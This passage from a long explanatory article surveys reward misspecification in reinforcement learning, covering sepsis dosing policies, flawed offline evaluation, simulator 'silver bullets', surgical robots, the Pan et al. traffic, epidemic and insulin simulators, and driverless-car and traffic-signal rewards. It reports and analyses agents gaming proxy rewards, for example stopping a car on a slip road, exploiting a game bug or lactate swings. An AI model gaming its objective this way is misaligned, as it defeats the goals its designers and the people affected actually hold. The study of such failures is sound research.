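Here *r* is the reward for the next window, *s′* is the patient's condition at the end of it, and the last term is the value of the best dose at that point. The discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network until its estimates roughly fit this equation across all the recorded windows. The policy then chooses the dose with the highest estimate.

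The "max" is the weak point because the dose that looks best in the next window may be one that doctors hardly ever gave to such a patient. If the network overestimates that dose's value, no record corrects the mistake, and the equation carries the overestimate back to earlier decisions. Raghu and colleagues knew that these networks often overestimate values and used a variant that reduces the problem.

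### Why survival is a difficult reward

The simplest reward is zero until the end of the stay, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used this reward in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Stays in their data lasted 13 windows on average, so the algorithm typically had to judge 13 decisions from a single outcome. With 25 options per window, 13 windows allow more than 10<sup>18</sup> sequences of treatment, and the data covered 19,275 patients. The outcome is also weak evidence about any one decision because, as Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smart Imitator*, patients can survive despite a poor dose or die after good ones.

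Discounting also creates an incentive to prolong the stays of patients the policy cannot save. Gottesman and colleagues set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death, and discounted it by 5% per four-hour window. A death after 13 windows therefore scores −51, while a death 28 hours later, after 20 windows, scores −36. This resembles the incentive at Newark Beth Israel, but it comes from a mathematical convention rather than a regulator's deadline. Gottesman and colleagues did not report a policy that exploited it.

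Because survival is known so late, many designers add intermediate rewards. A common choice is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher totals meaning worse failure. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) prefers it to mortality because doctors can calculate it at any moment and it has 25 possible values instead of two. Designers can also train a separate model to predict the odds of death and reward the treatment software when those odds fall. This ties the reward more closely to survival, but the model's mistakes then affect the reward too. If the model has learned that patients on high doses tend to die, withholding the drug may lower the predicted odds of death without helping the patient.

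### One reward formula and its loopholes

Raghu and colleagues combined SOFA with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Their reward for each window was

*r* = −0.025 · [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 · (change in SOFA) − 2 · tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For small changes, tanh is close to its input, but it always stays between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points per window. At the end of the stay, the policy received +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. Raghu and colleagues chose the weights so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh this final one.

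The formula gives lactate far more weight than organ failure. The policy earns 1.52 points when lactate falls by one unit (1 mmol per litre) and 0.125 when SOFA falls by one point. If a patient's SOFA score rose by 12 points out of a possible 24 while lactate fell by one unit, the reward would still be slightly positive.

The cap on lactate also makes it possible to earn points for getting nowhere. Suppose lactate jumps by four units in one window and then falls by one unit in each of the next four:

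| Window | Change in lactate | Reward from lactate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −1 | +1.52 |
| 3 | −1 | +1.52 |
| 4 | −1 | +1.52 |
| 5 | −1 | +1.52 |
| Total | 0 | +4.09 |

The patient is back where they started, but the policy has scored about 4 points more than it would have by keeping lactate steady. Survival is worth 30 points more than death, so, ignoring discounting, a policy that maximised this reward would trade as much as 14 percentage points of a patient's chance of survival for one such cycle. The StarCraft II agents exploited a similar flaw by letting shields recover and then shooting them down again. The SOFA term doesn't have this flaw, because a rise and a fall of the same size cancel exactly.

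This loophole is hypothetical. Raghu and colleagues did not report a policy that used it, and no doctor can raise and lower a patient's lactate at will. But a policy could learn to favor the wrong doses without full control of lactate. If lactate tends to jump in a crisis and fall gradually, the formula will overvalue doses that preceded a crisis the patient recovered from.

SOFA can also be gamed, because its circulation score depends partly on the vasopressor dose. Larger doses add points, since a patient who needs them has a failing circulation. Stopping the drug can therefore lower the score at once, even if the patient's blood pressure remains too low. This comes close to tampering, because the treatment is part of the measurement. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, uses a SOFA-based reward with an added penalty for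 vasopressors. The penalty discourages needless doses but also strengthens the incentive to withhold necessary ones.

SOFA scores also change in steps. A patient with a platelet count of 102 gets the same score as one with 149, and a better score than one with 99. A policy could earn a full point by raising the count slightly across the threshold, and nothing for a much larger improvement above it. This kind of incentive produces bunching just past the threshold. *TECM* (2025) replaces the steps with smooth curves for this reason. That removes the extra reward for crossing a threshold, but the policy can still lower the score without helping the patient.

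*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses the 2017 formula with the same weights, but subtracts a further 10 points when a treatment breaks sepsis guidelines. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) instead limits lactate, to keep the policy away from unstable conditions that the reward does not fully capture. Both additions protect against dangers that the designers anticipated.

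Yu and Huang raise a more basic objection, that short-term indicators of this kind may not track mortality at all. Testing this requires changing only the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does this by training policies with the same algorithm and settings on four different rewards: survival alone, SOFA and lactate, an early-warning score, and a reward learned from clinical narratives.

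### The AI Clinician and its critics

Researchers have tested most recent sepsis policies only on records or simulated patients. Wang and colleagues built a simulator for each patient, trained only on that patient's own record and partly structured by physiological equations. They found that a policy's performance depended on when it could intervene and how closely its training matched the individual patient. But a patient's record contains only one course of treatment, so the simulator has to estimate the effects of any other. Perera and colleagues used 19,711 sepsis records and report that their method lowered estimated mortality by 19.6% compared with the best alternative. That figure is a prediction, because nobody treated patients according to the policy.

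Researchers were predicting that learned treatment policies would reduce deaths before the current methods existed. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. One study estimated that following a policy's blood sugar targets would reduce the 90-day death rate from 31% to 24.7%. Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers still needed to validate these systems in real clinical settings.

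The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018. It learned fluid and vasopressor doses from intensive-care records, with 90-day survival as its goal. Among patients it had not learned from, deaths were least common where the doctors' doses had matched its recommendations, which was part of the evidence for the system. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice, based its model on the AI Clinician and described such systems as having "immense potential" to reduce mortality.

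Earlier in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues had shown why a match between doses is weak evidence. They trained their own sepsis policy and plotted deaths against the gap between its recommended dose and the actual dose. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For the policy that never treats, the gap is just the dose the patient received, and doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often.

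Researchers also use a more formal method, importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembles the policy's recommendations. If the policy always recommends exactly one dose, a patient counts only if the doctors chose that dose in every window. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match it for 13 successive windows. In the test data of Gottesman and colleagues, an average of 25 patients out of 3,855 counted towards the learned policy's score. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 windows instead of 13.

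On one version of this test, a policy of never treating anyone scored best. Its score counted only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. Judging a hospital by its raw survival rate after it has turned away the sickest patients would be the same error.

Another method builds a statistical model from the records and uses it to calculate how patients would fare under the learned policy. In the scoring system of Gottesman and colleagues, doctors earned about 30 points, and a policy that saved every patient in stays of average length would have earned about 50. The learned policy scored about 70 in the model. To earn that score with real patients, it would have had to save all of them and cut the average stay by more than half.

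Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team helped write this criticism, which concerned the field's methods in general. Jeter and colleagues later criticised the AI Clinician directly. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied with further details in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), and maintained that the system had demonstrated how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations. Yu and Huang have since proposed an estimator that varies less from sample to sample, which helps but cannot supply outcomes for treatments that patients never received.

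### How rare treatments became certain cures

A simulator built from the same records has the same gaps, no matter how many simulated patients an agent treats. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes this problem in GYMIC, a sepsis simulator. GYMIC's designers trained a neural network to predict a patient's next condition from earlier conditions and treatments. An agent could then choose one of 25 treatments, receive the predicted next condition, and repeat this until the simulated patient left intensive care or died.

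Doctors had given some treatments only a few times, and every patient who received them had recovered, so the network predicted that these treatments would always work. Liventsev and colleagues call them "silver bullets" that guarantee success in the simulator but could be very harmful in reality.

A treatment given to only a few patients can easily have a perfect survival record by chance. Suppose doctors give a treatment that has no effect to three patients who each have a 21% risk of death, the mortality rate in Gottesman and colleagues' data. The probability that all three survive is 0.79³, or about 49%. If a database contains many rare combinations of treatment and condition, some will have perfect records, and an agent that searches for the highest reward will find them.

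GYMIC's designers proposed an additional penalty for high doses. This would make some silver bullets less attractive, but a rare low-dose treatment could still look like a certain cure. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) addresses the gaps more directly. Its simulator predicts what will happen to a patient partly by looking up similar patients. This works poorly for unusual cases, so a second network determines when to rely more on a simpler general model of the disease. Parbhoo and colleagues report better predictions for both sepsis and HIV than with either approach alone, though a general model's predictions are also guesses for treatments that almost nobody has received.

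### Flawed rewards, thin data and faulty tests

A policy can produce nonsensical results because its reward is poorly designed or because a sound reward is paired with a bad simulator. Writers on medical AI often treat these failures as one problem. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a review of 46 studies, warn of "reward hacking", in which a poorly designed reward lets a system collect points by physically nonsensical means. One way to distinguish the causes is to ask how the policy would score on its own reward function if doctors used it on real patients.

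| Failure | Source of the problem | Would it score well with real patients? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning points as lactate jumps and slowly recovers (hypothetical) | Reward | Yes | Change the formula |
| Recommending very little treatment for the sickest patients | Thin data | No | Stay close to treatments doctors have used |
| Prescribing silver bullets | Simulator built on thin data | No | Correct the simulator |
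| Ranking "never treat" as the best policy | Evaluation | No | Check which patients count |

Gottesman and colleagues observed the failure in the second row. Nearly all patients with very high SOFA scores had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on comparable untreated patients, so it inferred that withholding treatment, which had almost never been tried, might be better. Survival was the right reward, and the algorithm would have scored worse if real patients had died for lack of treatment, but its estimate of how to improve survival was wrong. Raghu and colleagues also found that their policy differed from doctors' practice for the sickest patients. They attributed this to a lack of data and advised against relying on the policy for those patients.

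The silver bullets are closer to reward hacking, because an agent can collect high rewards by exploiting an error in its simulated environment. The simulated robot that slid along the ground instead of walking also exploited such an error. In both cases the fault is in the simulator, so changing only the reward would not fix it.

A faulty test becomes harmful when researchers use it to choose among many policies, because the test score is then a proxy objective too. The policy with the highest score may be the one whose score is most inflated by the test's errors.

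Limiting the treatments an agent can choose can also cause failures. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. The overuse disappeared when it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

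### Cost as a proxy for illness

A poor proxy can do harm even when no agent exploits it. The clearest medical example is a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically flagged a patient for the extra help.

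The program did not use race as an input, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score was based on predicted cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because of unequal access to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models that differed in the label, meaning the quantity each one learned to predict. They compared the patients whom each model placed in the highest-risk group:

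| What the model predicted | Share of Black patients in the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected.

This was a bad proxy but not reward hacking, because the program did not try out actions or look for ways to get a higher score. It predicted costs well for both groups, but people had made the mistake of using cost as a stand-in for illness. More data or a better algorithm would have reproduced the difference in spending more faithfully. Chronic conditions are a better label for illness, but a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

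### Surgical robots

In surgery, the evidence of reward hacking is still mostly hypothetical. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies and found no report of a robot autonomously carrying out a reinforcement learning policy in a living human patient. They estimate that 65% to 70% of the research was done only in simulation. To illustrate reward hacking, they describe an agent that vibrates its tool to exploit a reward for short movements. Their figures for how much such failures reduce success also come from simulations.

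Some designers have closed loopholes in advance. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024) trains a robot to grasp a piece of tissue and pull it aside. After the grasp, the robot loses points at each step according to how far the tissue still has to move. Without a penalty before the grasp, it could score better by hovering beside the tissue and never grasping it. The designers therefore added a constant penalty before the grasp, 1.2 times as large as the penalty at the start of the pull, so that grasping the tissue always reduces the penalty.

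Most failures that researchers have observed on physical robots have other explanations. In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024), a robot had to reach a piece of tissue's attachment point and cut it. It succeeded in five of seven trials and stopped just short of the target in the other two. The researchers suspect that the real tissue looked too different from the simulated tissue in the training data. If they are right, the fault was in the robot's perception, and a better reward function would not help.

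Shahid and colleagues also describe a trade-off like the one in sepsis. Rewarding a surgical robot only for completing the task leaves fewer loopholes, but the robot may rarely complete a long task by chance, so it has little to learn from. Frequent rewards for speed, short movements or gentle force make learning easier. However, they cite research finding that performance measures in robotic surgery rarely correlate with patients' outcomes, so a robot could improve on all of these measures without making operations safer.

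## What do learning agents do in traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators?

In medicine, researchers often cannot tell whether a strange policy comes from a flawed reward or from too little data. A simulator removes this difficulty because researchers can write one formula for the proxy objective and another for the true objective, train an agent on the first and score it on the second. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this for nine flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, and several later experiments reuse their simulators.

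### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of the remaining cars. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. There are two road layouts, one where a slip road joins a motorway and one where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

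The epidemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas, with five levels of restrictions. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current level. In the insulin simulator, the agent reads the blood sugar of a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and decides how much insulin to give. The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

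Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes on each flawed reward. Depending on the simulator, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

| Simulator | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as models grew? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
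| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises illness too lightly | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
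| Riverraid | Points | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the models grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice.

### Misweighted, wrongly conceived and too narrow

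A misweighted proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly. Suppose a city wants short journeys and low carbon emissions. The true objective deducts one point per minute of travel and one point per unit of emissions. The proxy deducts the same amount for travel time but only a tenth of a point per unit of emissions. A driving style that saves 2 minutes and adds 5 units of emissions then loses 3 points on the true objective but gains 1.5 on the proxy.

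A wrongly conceived proxy, which Pan and colleagues call "ontological", uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Congestion could reasonably be measured by how long journeys take or by average speed, but an agent may find a way to raise the speed without shortening the journeys.

A proxy can also have too narrow a scope, covering only some of the places or times that matter. A city that cannot afford to monitor every road might measure speeds only on motorways. A traffic controller could then improve its score by pushing congestion on to local streets.

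In these experiments, only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered the true reward as models grew, compared with three of the four based on wrong concepts. The one proxy with too narrow a scope also lowered it. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but it is plausible that wrong weights do less damage than wrong concepts. An agent with slightly wrong weights is still rewarded for everything its designers care about, whereas an agent with the wrong concept may get no reward for one of those things.

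### The car that never merges

The clearest result comes from the slip road simulation, where the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small models learned to merge on to the motorway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. This gave a higher average speed than merging, because the motorway cars greatly outnumber the cars on the slip road and no longer had to slow down to make room.

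Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and another is about to join. If it merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If it stops instead, the other 20 can drive at 22, and the average across all 21 is 20 × 22 ÷ 21 = 20.95. Stopping raises the proxy by almost 5%, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

Stopping the car raises the average speed whenever the other 20 cars can then go faster than 21 metres per second. If there were only five other cars, they would have to exceed 24. The trick is therefore easier on a busy motorway, because each driver needs to gain less speed. It would be easier still if the average left out stationary cars, since the measured speed would then be 22.

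Holding the car back briefly could even serve the true objective. If the stretch of road is 2 kilometres long, each of the 20 motorway drivers saves about 9 seconds, or 182 seconds in total. The average journey gets shorter if the waiting driver loses less than that total of about three minutes, and longer if the driver loses more. The average speed stays at 20.95 however long the car waits, so the proxy gives the agent no signal for when to let it go.

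### Sudden changes as models grow

Pan and colleagues call a change like the one on the slip road a phase transition. Beyond a certain model size, the proxy reward rises quickly, the true reward drops, and the agent behaves in a visibly different way. This is a problem for anyone who tests a small model and assumes that a larger one will do the same things slightly better.

A larger network does not always make an agent more capable, so the researchers also varied three other things. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell, although the same proxy had done no harm when they changed only the model's size. In the traffic simulator, they let the agent set its acceleration more precisely, which lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic simulator,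 they increased random testing, which gave the agent better information. The true reward tended to fall slightly, and the proxy reward showed no clear change.

More capable agents sometimes did better on both the proxy and the true objective. In Riverraid, the true objective was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger models flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points.

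Some agents trained on this "pacifist" reward found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. The stationary plane couldn't crash and had nothing to shoot at, so these agents collected a high reward. Dharna and colleagues would class this as a fault in the environment rather than in the reward.

The evidence for sudden changes rests on fairly few policies. For the slip road, Pan and colleagues published a set of 23 policies that one of the researchers could clearly label as acceptable or problematic, and 7 were problematic. The acceptable policy they used for comparison had a single hidden layer of four units, far smaller than current AI systems. The experiments show that sudden changes can happen, but we can't use them to predict the size at which a different system would have one.

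### An unpopular lockdown and an expensive treatment

When the reward in the epidemic simulator covered public health and the economy but left out political cost, the larger model tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues still count the policy as a failure because it imposed strict rules when there were few visible signs of infection, which might provoke unrest.

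Many public health officials would probably call this good policy. Whether it is a failure depends on how much political cost should count, which can't be determined from the simulator. The simulated residents don't protest or vote, so political cost exists only as a term in the true reward function.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a worse outcome from the same omission. Their agent kept restrictions high even when infection rates were low. The same flaw in a reward can evidently lead to quite different policies.

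Papers on the insulin experiments define the proxy and the true objective in opposite ways, so their results are easy to misread. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true objective, reasoning that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the larger model's treatment cost more overall. At those prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger model must have used more extra insulin than that for every visit it prevented.

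Later papers swap the true objective and the proxy. In the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the true objective is the patient's health and the proxy prioritises saving money. The agents in both studies saved money at the expense of the patient's health. By this standard, the larger models of 2022 behaved correctly when they spent more to reduce the risk. Even Pan and colleagues summarise the insulin simulator's purpose as minimising health risk, though they scored their agents on cost.

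In the later version, Laidlaw and colleagues also show how small changes add up. At each step, their example policy was only slightly more likely than a standard controller to give less insulin, but after many steps the patient's typical blood sugar was far outside the healthy range. A doctor who checked individual doses might have seen nothing alarming.

### How a correlated proxy can fail

In most cases, these proxy rewards were strongly and positively correlated with the true reward, even where training on the proxy had lowered the true reward. To test whether the proxies had failed because they had little to do with their goals, Pan and colleagues took two versions of each model, one from the first 1% of training and the one that later achieved the highest proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward. The pairs with the highest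 correlations did not lead to reward hacking, so a high correlation is still some reassurance.

The slip road was the exception. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation there between average speed and the true reward, because they sampled their own learning agents, some of which blocked the slip road. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in the same simulator, but they sampled a policy that imitated ordinary human driving, and human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road.

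The first four rows of this invented example describe ordinary traffic, in which 21 cars travel 2 kilometres at various speeds. In the last row, one car has waited on the slip road for an hour.

| Situation | Average speed (m/s) | Average journey so far (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 14 | 143 |
| Moderate traffic | 16 | 125 |
| Light traffic | 18 | 111 |
| Very light traffic | 20 | 100 |
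| Slip road blocked | 20.95 | 258 |

Across the first four rows, the correlation between speed and journey time is −0.99, so faster traffic goes with shorter journeys, as planners would expect. Someone with records only of ordinary traffic would conclude that average speed was an almost perfect proxy for journey time. Adding the last row changes the correlation to +0.40.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. They start from a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving, and calculate

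*r* = average of [(*P* − mean of *P*) ÷ *σ*<sub>P</sub>] × [(*T* − mean of *T*) ÷ *σ*<sub>T</sub>]

Here *P* is the proxy reward, *T* is the true reward, and each *σ* is a standard deviation. The averages cover only the situations and actions that occur under the baseline policy. If *r* is above zero, *P* counts as a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline policy. This definition excludes agents that maximise a quantity unrelated to the goal, and mediocre policies that still beat the baseline.

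Their agents met this definition in all three simulators that model public or medical problems. The rewards below are negative because they count penalties, so figures closer to zero are better.

| True reward (median of five training runs) | Baseline policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
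| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulator, optimising average speed made the true reward about 25 times worse than imitating human drivers.

A correlation calculated this way cannot guarantee anything about unfamiliar behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the definition lets proxy and goal differ by any amount in situations the baseline policy never reaches. An agent that optimises hard may exploit those situations. These researchers use the simulators mainly to test ways of containing or repairing flawed rewards, and Pan and colleagues also tested detectors of bad policies.

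### What the simulators leave out

If a city deployed the slip-road policy, people would notice the problem within minutes. Drivers stuck behind the stationary car would sound their horns, drive round it or call the police, and somebody would switch the system off. The simulated drivers can't do any of this because they are programmed only to drive fast and keep their distance. Obvious failures like this are therefore less likely to last on a real road than failures that add a minute to some journeys and that nobody traces to the controller.

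The simulators also can't show how common reward hacking is, because researchers have chosen flawed proxies and adjusted the training so that the flaws would matter. Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned their training settings mainly so that agents would optimise the proxy properly and hack it. That is sensible for testing a remedy, but their 100% failure rate can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary projects.

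Every result also depends on a true objective that the researchers wrote themselves. A real patient, hospital and insurer might each write a different one, as the swapped roles in the insulin simulator illustrate.

### Reward functions for driverless cars

Designers also make such mistakes unintentionally. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten in detail, usually with help from their authors. One test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score.

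They then asked how often a car could crash before the reward function would favour leaving it parked. If *p* is the probability of completing the trip safely, the break-even point is where

*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash)

and *G* is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, nothing for staying parked, and loses 100 points in a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, success is worth 10 points and a crash halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.905, which works out at one crash per 100 kilometres. With a reward this simple, the crash penalty is the accepted distance between crashes, so a designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres has to deduct a million points.

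Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but that hardly changes the result.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An unskilled agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. They compared reward functions rather than the behaviour of trained cars. An agent that can reach its destination safely still earns more reward by doing so than by crashing, so the wrong ranking matters most when the agent cannot reach its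 destination safely.

Another common practice is reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Some designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, others for overtaking or for not changing lanes. Each is a proxy that can conflict with good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The designers who trained cars in the racing game reported that their cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

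Knox and colleagues saw no spectacular loopholes like the endless circling in CoastRunners. They suspect designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had trained an agent, watched what it did, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This catches obvious failures, but it fits the reward to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues observed suggest a reward adjusted on a small model might fail with a larger one.

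More recent designers look for loopholes before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner for driverless cars and a standard score that compares its planned path with up to three paths that human raters have judged. The paper identifies two weaknesses in using this score as a reward. The score checks the car's position only 3 and 5 seconds ahead and ignores where the car goes in between, a distance of 30 metres at 15 metres per second. It also uses only the best match among the raters' paths, so a planner could specialise in whichever path is easiest to imitate. The designers therefore checked the position every second during training and averaged over the raters' paths, with weights that the planner could not influence. They still reported results with the original score, which lets readers compare their planner with others.

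Designers can now also ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried this with Google's Gemini 3 in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators. In one version, Gemini received a very detailed description that another model had written from the code of the true reward. The researchers then measured how closely the new reward's ranking of simulated runs matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

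When the true objective in the traffic simulator was average speed alone, the model's reward matched it perfectly, scoring 1.00. When the objective also included safe distances between cars, the score fell to 0.17, meaning that the model's reward and the true one agreed on just under 60% of pairs of runs. The model could not reproduce this trade-off between speed and distance even with a description more detailed than most people could provide. Asking a model to compare imagined outcomes worked better in most cases.

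### Reward functions for traffic lights

*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) compared four agents at a simulated crossroads. The agents differed only in their reward.

| Reward | Average waiting time (s) | Average queue (vehicles) | Vehicles that got through | Average travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less waiting | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 |
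| Shorter queues | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 |
| Reduction in waiting since the last step | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 |
| Higher average speed | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 |

The agent in the first row was the worst of the four, letting through 283 fewer vehicles than the agent in the last row and leaving almost 80 in the queue. Yet it had by far the lowest average travel time, so a city that judged its traffic lights by this figure alone would choose it. Its average was probably low because the measure covers only vehicles that have completed their journeys. Vehicles stuck at the lights are left out, just as refused patients were left out of the invented hospital's survival rate.

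The agent was supposed to reduce waiting, but vehicles waited longer under its control than under any of the others. It had failed to learn its objective, which is not reward hacking, and the low travel time was an artifact of how travel time was measured.

Average speed, the proxy that failed on the slip road, worked best overall at the crossroads. It led to the shortest queues, the most vehicles served and the lowest carbon emissions. However, Mundane and colleagues had proposed this reward themselves and tested it at only one junction. It may have worked partly because their simulator limits each green phase to 50 seconds, so the agent could not hold a side road at red indefinitely, as the agent on the slip road did. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the formula.

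In a second version, the researchers weighted each vehicle's speed by its mass, because heavy vehicles waste more fuel when they have to brake and accelerate. A 12,000-kilogram bus then counts as much as 60 motorcycles, even when it is empty. That weighting may be about right for emissions, but it would be a poor measure of people's time.

Rewards based on delays or queues can also lead an agent to switch the lights very often to relieve whichever queue is longest at the moment, which breaks up groups of moving vehicles and causes stop-and-go traffic. Designers usually respond with minimum green times or a penalty for switching. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) added two penalties to a reward based on average delay, one for letting a queue on a side street grow too long and one for ending a green phase while many vehicles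 were still waiting to use it. The researchers trained the agent with and without these penalties and found that they made training much faster but hardly changed the final model. Knox and colleagues found that research on driving lacked this kind of comparison, which in this case suggests that the reward shaping was harmless.

Most of these rewards leave out pedestrians. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviews 44 studies and finds only two whose rewards also covered other ways of travelling, such as walking. The rest used combinations of vehicle delay, queue length, waiting time, speed and the number of vehicles served. An agent trained on such a reward is not penalised for keeping pedestrians waiting, so it will let them cross only when that suits the vehicle traffic or a fixed rule forces it to.

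## How have real transport measures and signals been gamed?

People devised all the documented schemes for gaming real transport measures and signals, though software carried out some of them. In the simulators, by contrast, learning agents found the loopholes by themselves.

### Longer timetables for the same flights

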